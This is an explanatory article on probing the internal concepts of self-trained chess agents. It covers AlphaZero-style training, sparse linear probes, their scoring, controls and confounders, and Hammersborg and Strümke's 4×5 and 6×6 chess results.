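# Probing the internal concepts of self-trained game-playing agents in small environments

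## Self-play agents and why researchers use small boards

A self-play agent is a program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself. It starts with the rules and a neural network with random parameters, and it never sees a game between people. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the trained chess agent lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship winner.

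A trained agent's knowledge of the game is stored in its network's parameters and can't be read from them directly. Concept probing is one way to investigate it. Researchers choose a human concept such as "in check", record the network's internal activity on many positions, and test whether a small separate model can predict from that activity whether the concept applies. Self-play agents suit this test because they learn without human games, whereas a network trained on human data may have picked up human-like features from that data. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose AlphaZero partly for this reason in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

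AlphaZero was also far too expensive for most people to rebuild, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained their own agents on 4×5 and 6×6 boards in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*. Other groups have used Hex, Connect Four and similar games.

### How an agent learns from its own games

The network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs:

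$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. The *policy* $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each possible next move. The *value* $v$ is the expected result of the game for the player to move, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores future moves with a network-guided Monte Carlo tree search (*tree search* from here on) rather than just playing the move with the highest policy probability. Each pass of the search, called a simulation, follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search carries the value back along the line, reversing its sign at every move because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

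At each step down the tree the search has to pick a move to follow. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a rule that amounts to this: choose the move $a$ with the largest

$$q_a + k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $q_a$ is the average value found so far behind the move, $p_a$ is the move's policy probability, $n_a$ is the number of visits to the move, and $N$ is the number of visits to the position (with a minimum of 1). The constant $k$, which Braun sets to 1.5, controls how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. The move with the highest policy probability, 0.6, has 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. A less-visited move with probability 0.1, four visits and an average value of 0.05 scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so the next simulation tries that move. If it leads to poor results,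 its average drops and the search returns to the first move.

After the last simulation (AlphaZero used 800 per move in training), the search converts the visit counts at the current position into a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which are usually better than the network's own. Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn and that the network rates highly. The search finds a dangerous reply and spends its remaining visits on a safer move, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ gives the safer move a higher probability than the network did.

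The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result $z$. For every position it stores the position itself, the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result from the point of view of the player to move. Training draws batches from this store and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss that Silver and colleagues give as

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

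The squared difference $(z-v)^2$ penalises a predicted value that differs from the actual result. The second term, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$, is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's. It is the negative of the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's, and it is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The last term, $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, penalises large parameters, and $c$ sets the strength of that penalty.

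For example, a position might have three legal moves, with search probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and network probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the network's value is 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The cross-entropy is about 0.99, compared with a minimum of about 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The loss has no terms for checks, threats or material, so if the network comes to represent such things, it does so because they help to predict the search's choices and the results of games.

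Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* why self-play improves the agent. The policy plays better with search than alone, so games played with search contain something for the network to learn. Once the network has learnt it, the next search starts from a better policy. At first the network's guidance is worthless, and the only reliable information is the result of a finished game. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore attribute most early learning to chance checkmates, which lead the network to associate certain positions with winning. Plaat (2026) adds in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the games get harder at roughly the pace at which the learner can learn from them.

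Self-trained agents still depend on human input. AlphaZero's designers give it the complete rules, which its search needs to generate positions and score finished games. They also choose a board-shaped input and output.

### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A network of this kind computes its outputs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and the numbers it produces for a given position are its *activations*. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input describes the current position and the seven before it, along with castling rights, repetitions and move counters. The input then passes through twenty layers, each of which produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two "heads", which compute the policy and the value.

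From the second layer on, AlphaZero's layers have residual connections, also known as skip connections. Writing $\mathbf{h}^l$ for the activations of layer $l$,

$$\mathbf{h}^{l} = \text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{h}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{h}^{l-1})\big)$$

A layer with a skip connection copies the previous activations, adds a learned correction $g^l$, and sets any negative total to zero (ReLU). Information from the board can therefore pass through many layers with little change, whether or not the network has learnt anything about it, which makes probe results harder to interpret. Hammersborg and Strümke's 6×6 agent has skip connections and their 4×5 agent does not, so the two differ in more than board size.

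A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved at one point in training. McGrath and colleagues trained for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can study when a concept becomes readable, as well as in which layer.

All of this concerns the network without its search, which can be much weaker than the full agent. Braun's chess agent reached an Elo rating of 1,658 on his benchmark when it played straight from the policy and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times per move. A larger gap in Elo means a higher expected score for the stronger side. A probe reads only the network, and the agent may find tactics by search that the network does not represent at all.

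### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that a user specifies on the network's input and that returns a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

$$c(\text{position}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The output need not be yes or no. The difference in pawn count is a whole number, and Stockfish's total score for a position can vary continuously. To measure "mobility", a programmer has to decide how to score the freedom of each side's pieces, and another might decide differently.

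The definition is deliberately simple, so a computer can label as many positions as the experiment needs, and anyone can rerun the labelling. But a positive result applies only to the concept as defined. A probe for mobility, for example, tests for one particular formula, and chess players may mean something richer by the word.

### The case for small environments

The first reason to use a small board is that training takes less compute. Generating games is the most compute-intensive part of AlphaZero-style training. It typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, according to *Chessformer* (2026), a study of chess network design. A smaller game lets researchers use a smaller network and stop after far fewer games. Probing also takes less compute. Hammersborg and Strümke estimated that a probe on AlphaZero has to fit 2,304 variables per layer, based on 256 filters of size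 3×3, but McGrath and colleagues used all 16,384 activations, about seven times as many. If each filter in the small agents yields one number per square, the 4×5 agent has 640 activations per layer from its 32 filters, and the 6×6 agent has 2,304 from its 64.

Researchers can also repeat training when each run takes little compute. Two runs that differ only in their random starting parameters can produce different networks, so researchers cannot tell from a single run whether a finding is due to the method or to those starting parameters. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, picked Connect Four and Pentago because the games are hard enough to be interesting but take little enough compute to train many agents. They trained each configuration six times with different random seeds. McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on one further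 training run.

Board games in general let researchers define concepts in code, though researchers often mention this as another attraction of small boards. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 concept functions of their own for full-size chess and took more from Stockfish. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect their own two sides. They wrote programs that generate boards with and without a given concept, and they tested agents that Jones had already trained. They concede that some of these boards might never come up in self-play, but point out that the human games in the AlphaZero study were also unlike the agent's own.

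Researchers can solve some small games exactly, which is not feasible for full-size chess. Hammersborg and Strümke built the complete search tree for their 4×5 game, Silverman chess, and found that perfect play leads to a draw. They cite an estimate that finding the value of the starting position in the 8×8 game would require evaluating about 10¹²³ positions. In a solved game, a researcher can compare the agent's moves with perfect play rather than with a stronger program's evaluations. If a probe doesn't find a concept, the researcher can check whether the agent plays badly or plays well without it.

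The evidence is mixed on whether findings from small boards carry over to large ones. At least one regularity does carry over. Jones found that the Elo rating of Hex agents rises with the logarithm of training compute, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises his result as a coefficient that stays constant across board sizes. Braun considered using 7×7 and 9×9 Go to tune his chess system with less compute, but dropped the idea because the first player had a strong advantage, games were short, and the network learnt to predict results quickly. His games were exploratory, without a measured comparison, and they concerned training settings, not concepts. Still, an agent that can win quickly by moving first may have little use for concepts that matter in a long game.

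### The cost of full-size chess, then and now

Hammersborg and Strümke trained the 4×5 agent for 100 iterations of 250 games, or 25,000 games in total. The 6×6 agent, which plays a variant called Los Alamos chess, trained for 400 iterations of 500 games, or 200,000 in total. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and used 44 million games. It was that fast because 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips made for neural networks) generated the games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network. In 2022 Hammersborg and Strümke judged that this kind of training loop was beyond the computing resources of most research groups. Plaat, in a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, also considers computing power the obstacle, since the algorithm itself is quite feasible to rebuild.

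That judgement is now dated. In September 2026 Braun reported a full-size chess agent he had trained from random parameters in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER graphics cards and 80 logical processors. Renting the machine for the final run cost $43.20. The network has 6.32 million parameters and learnt from 3.25 million games, which Braun estimates took about 100 billion search simulations.

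| Agent | Board | Self-play games | Multiple of the 4×5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammersborg and Strümke, Silverman chess | 4×5 | 25,000 | 1 |
| Hammersborg and Strümke, Los Alamos chess | 6×6 | 200,000 | 8 |
| Braun | 8×8 | 3.25 million | 130 |
| AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues | 8×8 | 44 million | 1,760 |

Braun attributes the result to the whole system rather than to any single technique. The search runs in fast compiled code and sends positions from hundreds of simultaneous games to the graphics cards in batches. Most of the network's arithmetic uses eight-bit integers. A smaller network plays the games early in training, when play is still weak and a larger network would waste computation. The number of searches per move rises from 300 to 600 over the run.

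The 3,251 rating comes from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, with a fixed limit on the positions Stockfish could examine, and from a published calibration that converts those limits into ratings. Braun did not test his agent against unrestricted engines, and he puts it roughly 400 points below the top of the calibrated scale. The rating cannot be compared directly with AlphaZero's results, because AlphaZero played an older version of Stockfish at one minute per move. The $43.20 figure excludes the development experiments and the evaluation, so a group starting from nothing would spend more, though a group that follows Braun's published configuration might not spend much more.

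Researchers could already avoid the computation that self-play requires by training a network on another agent's games. *Chessformer*, for example, describes networks trained on a fixed set of games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. The training history of such a network does not show how concepts arise as an agent improves by learning from its own play.

The 2022 claim no longer holds for a researcher who wants a strong self-trained chess network to probe, though repeating AlphaZero's 44 million games is still a much larger undertaking. Repeated training runs on the full-size board are now affordable too, since six runs at Braun's price would cost about $260 and occupy one machine for 15 days. Small boards are still clearly better for experiments that need dozens of agents. They are also still the only boards on which a chess agent's play can be compared with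 a complete solution of its game.

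## How a concept probe is trained, scored and checked

Once training has finished, a researcher needs only the saved checkpoints and a set of labelled positions to probe an agent. McGrath and colleagues worked out the usual method for AlphaZero, and Hammersborg and Strümke took it over for their small boards. For a yes-or-no concept it goes like this:

1. Collect positions and run the concept's program on each one to get a label: 1 if the concept applies, 0 if it doesn't. Keep equal numbers of both.
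2. Feed the positions to one checkpoint of the network and record the activations of one layer. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
3. Fit a probe that predicts the labels from those activations, using most of the positions.
4. Score the probe on the positions left out.
5. Do the same for every other layer and checkpoint.

Step 4 needs fresh positions because a probe with thousands of weights can fit the quirks of its training set. Step 5 multiplies the work, since ten concepts, 20 layers and 50 checkpoints require 10,000 probes. McGrath and colleagues plot each concept's scores on a grid of layers against training steps, which they call a "what-when-where plot".

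### Fitting the probe

For a position with activations $\mathbf{h}$, the probe's prediction is

$$g(\mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the products and a constant $b$. The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 1.5 becomes 0.82, which is above 0.5, so the probe predicts that the concept applies. For a numerical concept, such as a pawn count, the probe leaves out the sigmoid.

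Fitting means finding the weights and the constant that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b) - c_i\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

where $c_i$ is the label of position $i$ and $N$ is the number of training positions. The first term is the average squared error. If the position in the example has label 1, it contributes (1 − 0.82)², or about 0.03. (Textbook logistic regression uses the cross-entropy here.) The second term, known as an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$.

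The L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight from zero to a small value $\varepsilon$ adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero unless the move reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda\varepsilon$.

Without a sparsity penalty, a probe could easily overfit, because an AlphaZero layer has 16,384 activations and McGrath and colleagues had at most 100,000 training positions per concept. They also wanted a probe too simple to learn complicated relationships itself, so that a high score would reflect the network rather than the probe. Hammersborg and Strümke also wanted sparsity because they were looking for concepts that the network represents compactly.

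The choice of $\lambda$ affects the result. McGrath and colleagues chose it for each probe on a validation set and then scored the probe on a separate test set. Hammersborg and Strümke fixed it at 0.01 for the small boards. In their 2023 follow-up on larger networks, *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, they tried two values and reported the higher score. That biases the score upwards, though probably very little with only two values.

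### How sparsity can hide a concept

McGrath and colleagues point out that a sparse probe can miss a concept that the network spreads over the board. Their example is a layer with one activation per square. An activation is positive if the opposing queen is on that square and the player to move can capture it, and otherwise it is zero. The layer represents "can capture the queen" perfectly, and summing the 64 activations is enough to read it.

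Suppose the positive activations all equal 1. With every weight at zero, the probe predicts 0.5 for every position. Putting a small weight $\varepsilon$ on one square reduces the average squared error by about $0.25f\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the fraction of positions in which that square's activation is 1. The reduction outweighs the penalty only if $f$ is greater than $4\lambda$, which is 4% when $\lambda$ is 0.01. If the queen is equally likely to be capturable on each of the 64 squares, each activation is 1 in only 0.8% of the positions in a balanced data set, so every weight stays at zero and the probe does no better than guessing.

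In real games, captures are possible on some squares more often than on others. A probe might keep weights on only a few squares that account for 60% of the possible captures. It would then classify 60% of the positive positions and all the negative ones correctly, for an accuracy of 80%, even though the layer contains the information needed for 100%.

The threshold also depends on the size of the activations. If the positive activations were 5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 4% to 0.8%, because a smaller weight would have the same effect. A layer with larger activations can therefore get a higher score at the same $\lambda$, unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

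### Scoring the probe

On a balanced set, guessing gets half the positions right. The chance-corrected accuracy puts guessing at 0 and perfection at 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = c_i] - 1$$

Here $M$ is the number of held-out positions, $\hat{c}_i$ is the probe's yes-or-no prediction, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A probe that gets 85,000 out of 100,000 positions right has an accuracy of 0.85 and a score of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70.

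Hammersborg and Strümke's 2022 paper gives a different formula, which their 2023 paper repeats. That formula sums the signed differences between predictions and labels, so a perfect probe would score −1, and false positives would cancel out false negatives. This is presumably a misprint, since both papers describe the score in words as accuracy corrected for guessing.

For numerical concepts, McGrath and colleagues use the coefficient of determination:

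$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

This is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average value $\bar{c}$.

With 100,000 independent held-out positions, the margin of error on a score of 0.70 is less than 0.01, so chance is rarely a plausible explanation for a high score. But a score on balanced data is a poor guide to how well the probe would detect the concept in real games. Suppose the concept applies in 2% of game positions, and the probe misclassifies 15% of the positions where it applies and 15% of those where it doesn't. The probe would flag 1.7% of all positions correctly and 14.7% wrongly, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

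### Why a probe measures accessibility

A chess network sees the whole board, and the concept is a function of the board. The activations therefore can't contain any information about the concept that the board doesn't. The general result is the data processing inequality:

$$I(c;\mathbf{h}^{l}) \le I(c;s)$$

The mutual information $I(c;x)$ measures how much knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $c$. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, the right-hand side is exactly 1 bit because the position $s$ determines the answer, so a layer can carry at most 1 bit of information about the concept.

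*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger version of this argument for language models. If no two inputs produce the same activations at a layer, one can in principle reconstruct the input from the activations, so the layer contains exactly as much information as the input. A probe of unlimited power would then get a perfect score at every layer, even in an untrained network.

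A layer can change how easy the information is to extract. On a board with only a king on e1 or a1 and an opposing rook on e8 or a8, the king is in check if the two pieces are on the same file. No weighted sum of the raw inputs can separate the checks from the other positions. Together, the two checks (e1 with e8, a1 with a8) use the same four inputs as the two non-checks (e1 with a8, a1 with e8), so the sums for each pair add up to the same total, whatever the weights. If both checks score above a threshold, at least one of the non-checks does too.

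One layer of a network can solve this. Let $k_{e1}$ be 1 if the king is on e1 and 0 otherwise, and define $r_{e8}$ and the others in the same way. The activation $\text{ReLU}(k_{e1} + r_{e8} - 1)$ is 1 only when the king is on e1 and the rook is on e8. A second activation does the same for the a-file. The sum of the two is 1 for a check and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on this layer gets a perfect score. The layer makes information that was already on the board linearly decodable.

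In the journal version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues interpret their scores this way, using a measure called predictive V-information. It includes only the information that a limited observer, such as a linear probe, can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from one layer to the next.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argue that for estimating mutual information, the most accurate probe is always best, however complex it is. They accept that a simple probe may reveal something about how the network organises the information, but say that "ease of extraction" needs a more rigorous definition. In a board game, the total amount of information is known in advance, so only ease of extraction is left to measure. A linear probe is therefore a sensible choice, although it will miss anything the network represents non-linearly.

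### Material: a high score without learning

Material difference shows how a probe can succeed when the network has learnt nothing. AlphaZero's input includes twelve grids of zeros and ones, one for each kind of piece on each side. Let $x_{k,q}$ be 1 if the player to move has a piece of kind $k$ on square $q$, and let $y_{k,q}$ be the same for the opponent. Then

$$\text{material difference} = \sum_{k}\sum_{q} v_k\,(x_{k,q} - y_{k,q})$$

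where $v_k$ is the value of the piece: conventionally 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This is already a weighted sum of the inputs. A linear probe without a penalty could read it perfectly from the raw board, and skip connections can carry the same inputs into later layers. Hammersborg and Strümke could in fact detect material advantage in their 6×6 agent before it had trained at all.

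With an L1 penalty, a probe that always predicts the average can do better on the fitting objective than an exact probe. An exact probe for material difference on the 8×8 board needs a weight for every piece on every square it can occupy, and the absolute values of those weights add up to 2,656. At 0.003, the smallest $\lambda$ that McGrath and colleagues used for numerical concepts, the penalty is about 8. The probe that always predicts the average has a squared error equal to the variance of the material difference, so it does better if the standard deviation is less than about 2.8 points, which is plausible for games between strong players. One player's total material varies much more, from 39 points at the start to a few in an endgame, so the penalty matters less.

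This would explain why McGrath and colleagues could read each player's piece count at every layer and stage of training, but the difference between the two counts only after training. They conclude that the later layers of the trained network encode the difference compactly. A high score for material is therefore weak evidence on its own, but a rise in a sparse probe's score does show that the network has changed.

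### Controls

Researchers now widely accept that probes need controls. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in language models' training data, describes the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

**Random labels.** Hammersborg and Strümke gave their positions random labels and got scores of about 0 in every layer, and McGrath and colleagues also got zero everywhere. This test is useful for catching mistakes, such as copies of the same position in both the training and held-out sets, but it can't measure how much a probe memorises. If every position has its own random label, the training labels carry no information about the held-out ones, so even a probe that memorised the whole training set would score about 0.

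In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and using the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task on held-out text only by recognising words and remembering their tags. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

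| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | Probe with a hidden layer: accuracy (%) | Probe with a hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer have almost the same accuracy, but on the random tags the linear probe gets 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe gets 92.8%. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Which layer ranks higher also depends on the measure, with the first ahead on accuracy and the second on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer and use them as a shortcut. Claims about which layer of a chess network "best" represents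 a concept have the same problem, since early layers may make the locations of individual pieces easier to read.

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is a normal part of knowing a language and see no reason to penalise it. They propose instead comparing the activations with a simplified version of those activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent.

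A chess version of Hewitt and Liang's control task could assign a random label to each combination of king squares, so that a probe could use labels it memorised in training on held-out positions. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Hammersborg and Strümke ran such a control.

Fitting the same probe to the input planes tests whether the concept was linearly decodable before the network processed them. Material without a penalty was, but the concept in the king-and-rook example wasn't. This control isn't enough by itself, because a layer can make a concept easier to decode by chance. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has more than twice as many activations, so even random parameters produce thousands of new combinations of the inputs, some of which may make the concept easier to decode.

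**An untrained network.** Probing the network with its initial random parameters accounts for those accidents and for anything that skip connections carry through. Belinkov notes that several studies have decoded significant information from random features, and in the table above the untrained network comes within a percentage point of ELMo's accuracy. McGrath and colleagues plot both baselines, with the raw input as layer 0 and the untrained network as training step 0. They use the same positions throughout, so a score that rises above both baselines must be due to training.

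**Shuffled boards.** *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, the study of Hex agents, adapts selectivity to board games in a different way. The researchers move the contents of every cell to another, randomly chosen cell, using the same rearrangement for all boards, and keep the true labels. They then feed the shuffled boards to the trained network and fit new probes. If a probe is right 90% of the time on real boards and 65% on shuffled ones, its selectivity is 0.25. (The chance-corrected accuracy of the same probe would be 0.80, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.)

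The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals but no meaningful Hex patterns. The control therefore removes any performance a probe could get from the number of pieces or another property that survives the shuffle. On the raw input, selectivity should be about zero, because a linear probe can rearrange its weights to match the shuffle.

Shuffling the boards doesn't replace the comparison with an untrained network, however. Many board-game networks use filters that combine neighbouring squares. Shuffling separates neighbouring pieces, so it could lower the probe's accuracy even in an untrained network, which would make the selectivity positive without any learning. The shuffled boards are also unlike any the agent was trained on, and that alone may make the network's activations abnormal.

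### Where the positions come from

Self-play produces the kind of positions the agent meets, in unlimited number. It is also the only practical source of complete games for small chess variants, because nobody keeps databases of human ones. However, the data may reflect one agent's habits. A strong agent may play the same few openings repeatedly, and a weak one may rarely reach a position in which the concept matters. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore mixed games from all their checkpoints and added noise to the choice of moves.

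Expert games are independent of the agent and contain positions that people find worth studying. But when a concept is rare, even a large database yields only a small dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative positions. The agent might also never reach the positions in expert games through its own play, so a low score could reflect unfamiliar positions rather than a missing concept.

Synthetic boards give the researcher the most control. In the Hex study, the negative boards match the statistics of the positive ones, except that the pieces forming the pattern are scattered at random. A probe therefore can't tell the two sets apart by counting pieces. It could still do well by using other differences, such as how clustered the pieces are, since pieces in a pattern are close together and scattered pieces usually aren't. To check for this kind of problem in its own field, *Excess Separability*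 proposes building the strongest possible classifier from the surface differences between the two sets and measuring how much the probe adds.

### Confounders

A confounder is another property that tends to occur with the concept. Suppose a network represents whether the opposing queen has left her starting square, but doesn't represent check. If the queen has moved in 80% of the positions with a check and in 40% of the others, a probe for "in check" can rely on whether the queen has moved and reach an accuracy of 70%, or a score of 0.40. Testing on held-out positions doesn't reveal the mistake, because the two properties also occur together there. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't reveal it either if the trained network learnt about the queen during training.

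A control can target a particular confounder that a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, using probes that predict whether transplanting a model's internal state from one point in a chain of reasoning will produce a correct answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where in the chain a state came from. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same point in the chain. A probe that used only the location would do equally well on the shuffled labels, but all 50 main probes did better on the real ones. In the chess example, a researcher could shuffle the "in check" labels separately among positions where the queen has moved and positions where it hasn't.

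This works only for confounders researchers have thought of, and sometimes the rules of the game make two concepts depend on each other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so a researcher can't change whether the opponent can capture the queen while leaving everything else about the position the same.

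### Encoded or used

A probe that passes every control shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. The probe and the network are trained separately, as Belinkov stresses, and the probe's score does not depend on the network's output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates the problem with artificial data. The researchers trained a network on data containing a property that varied at random and did not help with the task. A probe could still predict the property from the network's activations well above chance.

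A high probe score is still some evidence that an agent uses the concept. Belinkov cites work on language by Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the easier a property was to extract from a model, the more the model's predictions tended to agree with it. But this is a correlation across properties, so it can't show whether a model uses a particular one. To find out whether an agent uses a concept, researchers have to test its play or change its activations.

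A low score is just as hard to interpret. The network may represent the concept in a non-linear way, in a different layer, or across too many activations for a sparse probe to capture. It may also have its own version of the concept. McGrath and colleagues discuss this possibility for Stockfish's "threats" score, which combines the threats on the board with a judgement of how much each one matters. A network could detect every threat and the probe could still score low, because the network weighs the threats differently from Stockfish.

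## Probes alone: agents trained on 4×5 and 6×6 chess

In their 2022 study, Hammersborg and Strümke probed their 4×5 and 6×6 chess agents for four concepts: material advantage, a mate threat, a threat to the opponent's queen, and being in check. Probes are their only evidence, as they did not test how the agents play in constructed positions or intervene on the agents' activations. Some of the results are surprising, and most of the possible explanations would be easy to test on boards this small.

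### The environment and the two games

The agents play in an open-source chess program that lets the user choose the board size, the starting position, the castling rules and any mix of the standard pieces. Hammersborg and Strümke wrote it mainly in Python, partly so that the code for detecting concepts could reuse calculations from the game.

Python is slow, so the program stores positions as bitboards, which are integers with one bit per square. One bitboard might mark the squares a rook attacks and another the squares with enemy pieces. A single "and" operation on the two integers then finds every piece the rook can capture. Some other parts of the program compile to machine code. Several threads search the same tree, each with its own copy of the network, so the program doesn't need to collect positions into batches for a graphics card.

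The 4×5 game, Silverman chess, began as a 4×4 game that the mathematician David Silverman suggested in 1981. The first player won easily, so Silverman eventually added an empty row between the two lines of pawns. Each side starts with four pieces and four pawns, and together they fill 16 of the 20 squares.

The 6×6 game, Los Alamos chess, has no bishops, no castling and no double first step for pawns. Scientists at Los Alamos devised it in 1956 because their MANIAC I computer was too limited for the full game. It has about 4 × 10²⁹ possible positions, compared with about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ in standard chess, and a player has about 22 legal moves on average instead of 35.

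### The networks and the probing data

Both networks are convolutional, so each layer applies the same small filters at every square of the board. The 4×5 network starts with three of these layers, with 32 filters each. The 6×6 network has more layers, with 64 filters each, and it has skip connections, which the 4×5 network lacks.

Hammersborg and Strümke randomly sampled 10% of the positions from their noisy games between checkpoints, labelled them, and repeated this until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions for each concept. They fitted each probe on 80% of these positions and scored it on the other 20%.

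Overfitting is a minor concern with 400,000 training positions. The 4×5 agent has about 640 activations per layer, so each probe has about 625 training positions per weight, compared with about six in McGrath and colleagues' work on AlphaZero. Some positions probably appear in both the training and held-out sets, because openings on a 20-square board repeat often, but a probe with 640 weights can't memorise many of them.

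However, mixing the checkpoints means that many positions come from games by nearly untrained agents, so a low score could simply reflect how much these positions differ from those in the trained agent's own games. Scoring the probes again on games by the final checkpoint alone would show whether this matters.

### When and where the concepts appear

The study presents its scores as plots and describes them in words, without a table of values. The reported pattern is as follows.

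| Concept | 4×5 agent | 6×6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | Appears first, early in training | Decodable before training |
| Threat to the opponent's queen | Appears after about 30 iterations (7,500 games) | Appears during training, mainly in the first layers |
| Mate threat | Appears after about 50 iterations (12,500 games) | Decodable before training |
| Being in check | Weak throughout | Weak at first, then improves throughout training, mainly in the last layers |

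Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the order in the 4×5 agent to what helps a weak player win. When both sides move almost at random, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to stumble into checkmate. The queen controls more squares on average than any other piece, so a threat to capture it is also a good sign. They note that McGrath and colleagues saw the same tendency in AlphaZero.

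The order would look much the same if simpler concepts came first. Material is a weighted sum of the inputs, a threat to the queen depends on the pieces' relative positions, and checkmate depends on every possible escape. Check doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is about as simple as a threat to the queen but remains only weakly readable. Probing for a simple but nearly useless concept, such as whether the opponent's queen and king are on the same colour of square, could separate the two explanations. If that concept became readable as early as the threat to the queen, usefulness would be a poor explanation of the timing.

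The timing also comes from a single reported training run on each board. We can't use the 6×6 agent to confirm the order, because probes can read two of the concepts from the start of training. Three more runs of the 4×5 agent would take only 75,000 games. If the order of the first three concepts were random, the chance of all three new runs matching the original order would be 1 in 216.

In the 4×5 agent, all four scores level off after about 100 iterations, and Hammersborg and Strümke conclude that more experience is unlikely to strengthen the concepts. They say this happens whether or not training continues, but they also say the agent trained for 100 iterations, so it is unclear how much further training the claim is based on. The 6×6 agent's concepts keep developing even after it has found a winning style of play. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the larger board, where an agent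 needs more games to meet enough examples of each concept. But the 6×6 agent also played eight times as many games. Running the 4×5 agent for 800 iterations would match that number and show whether its scores have stopped rising.

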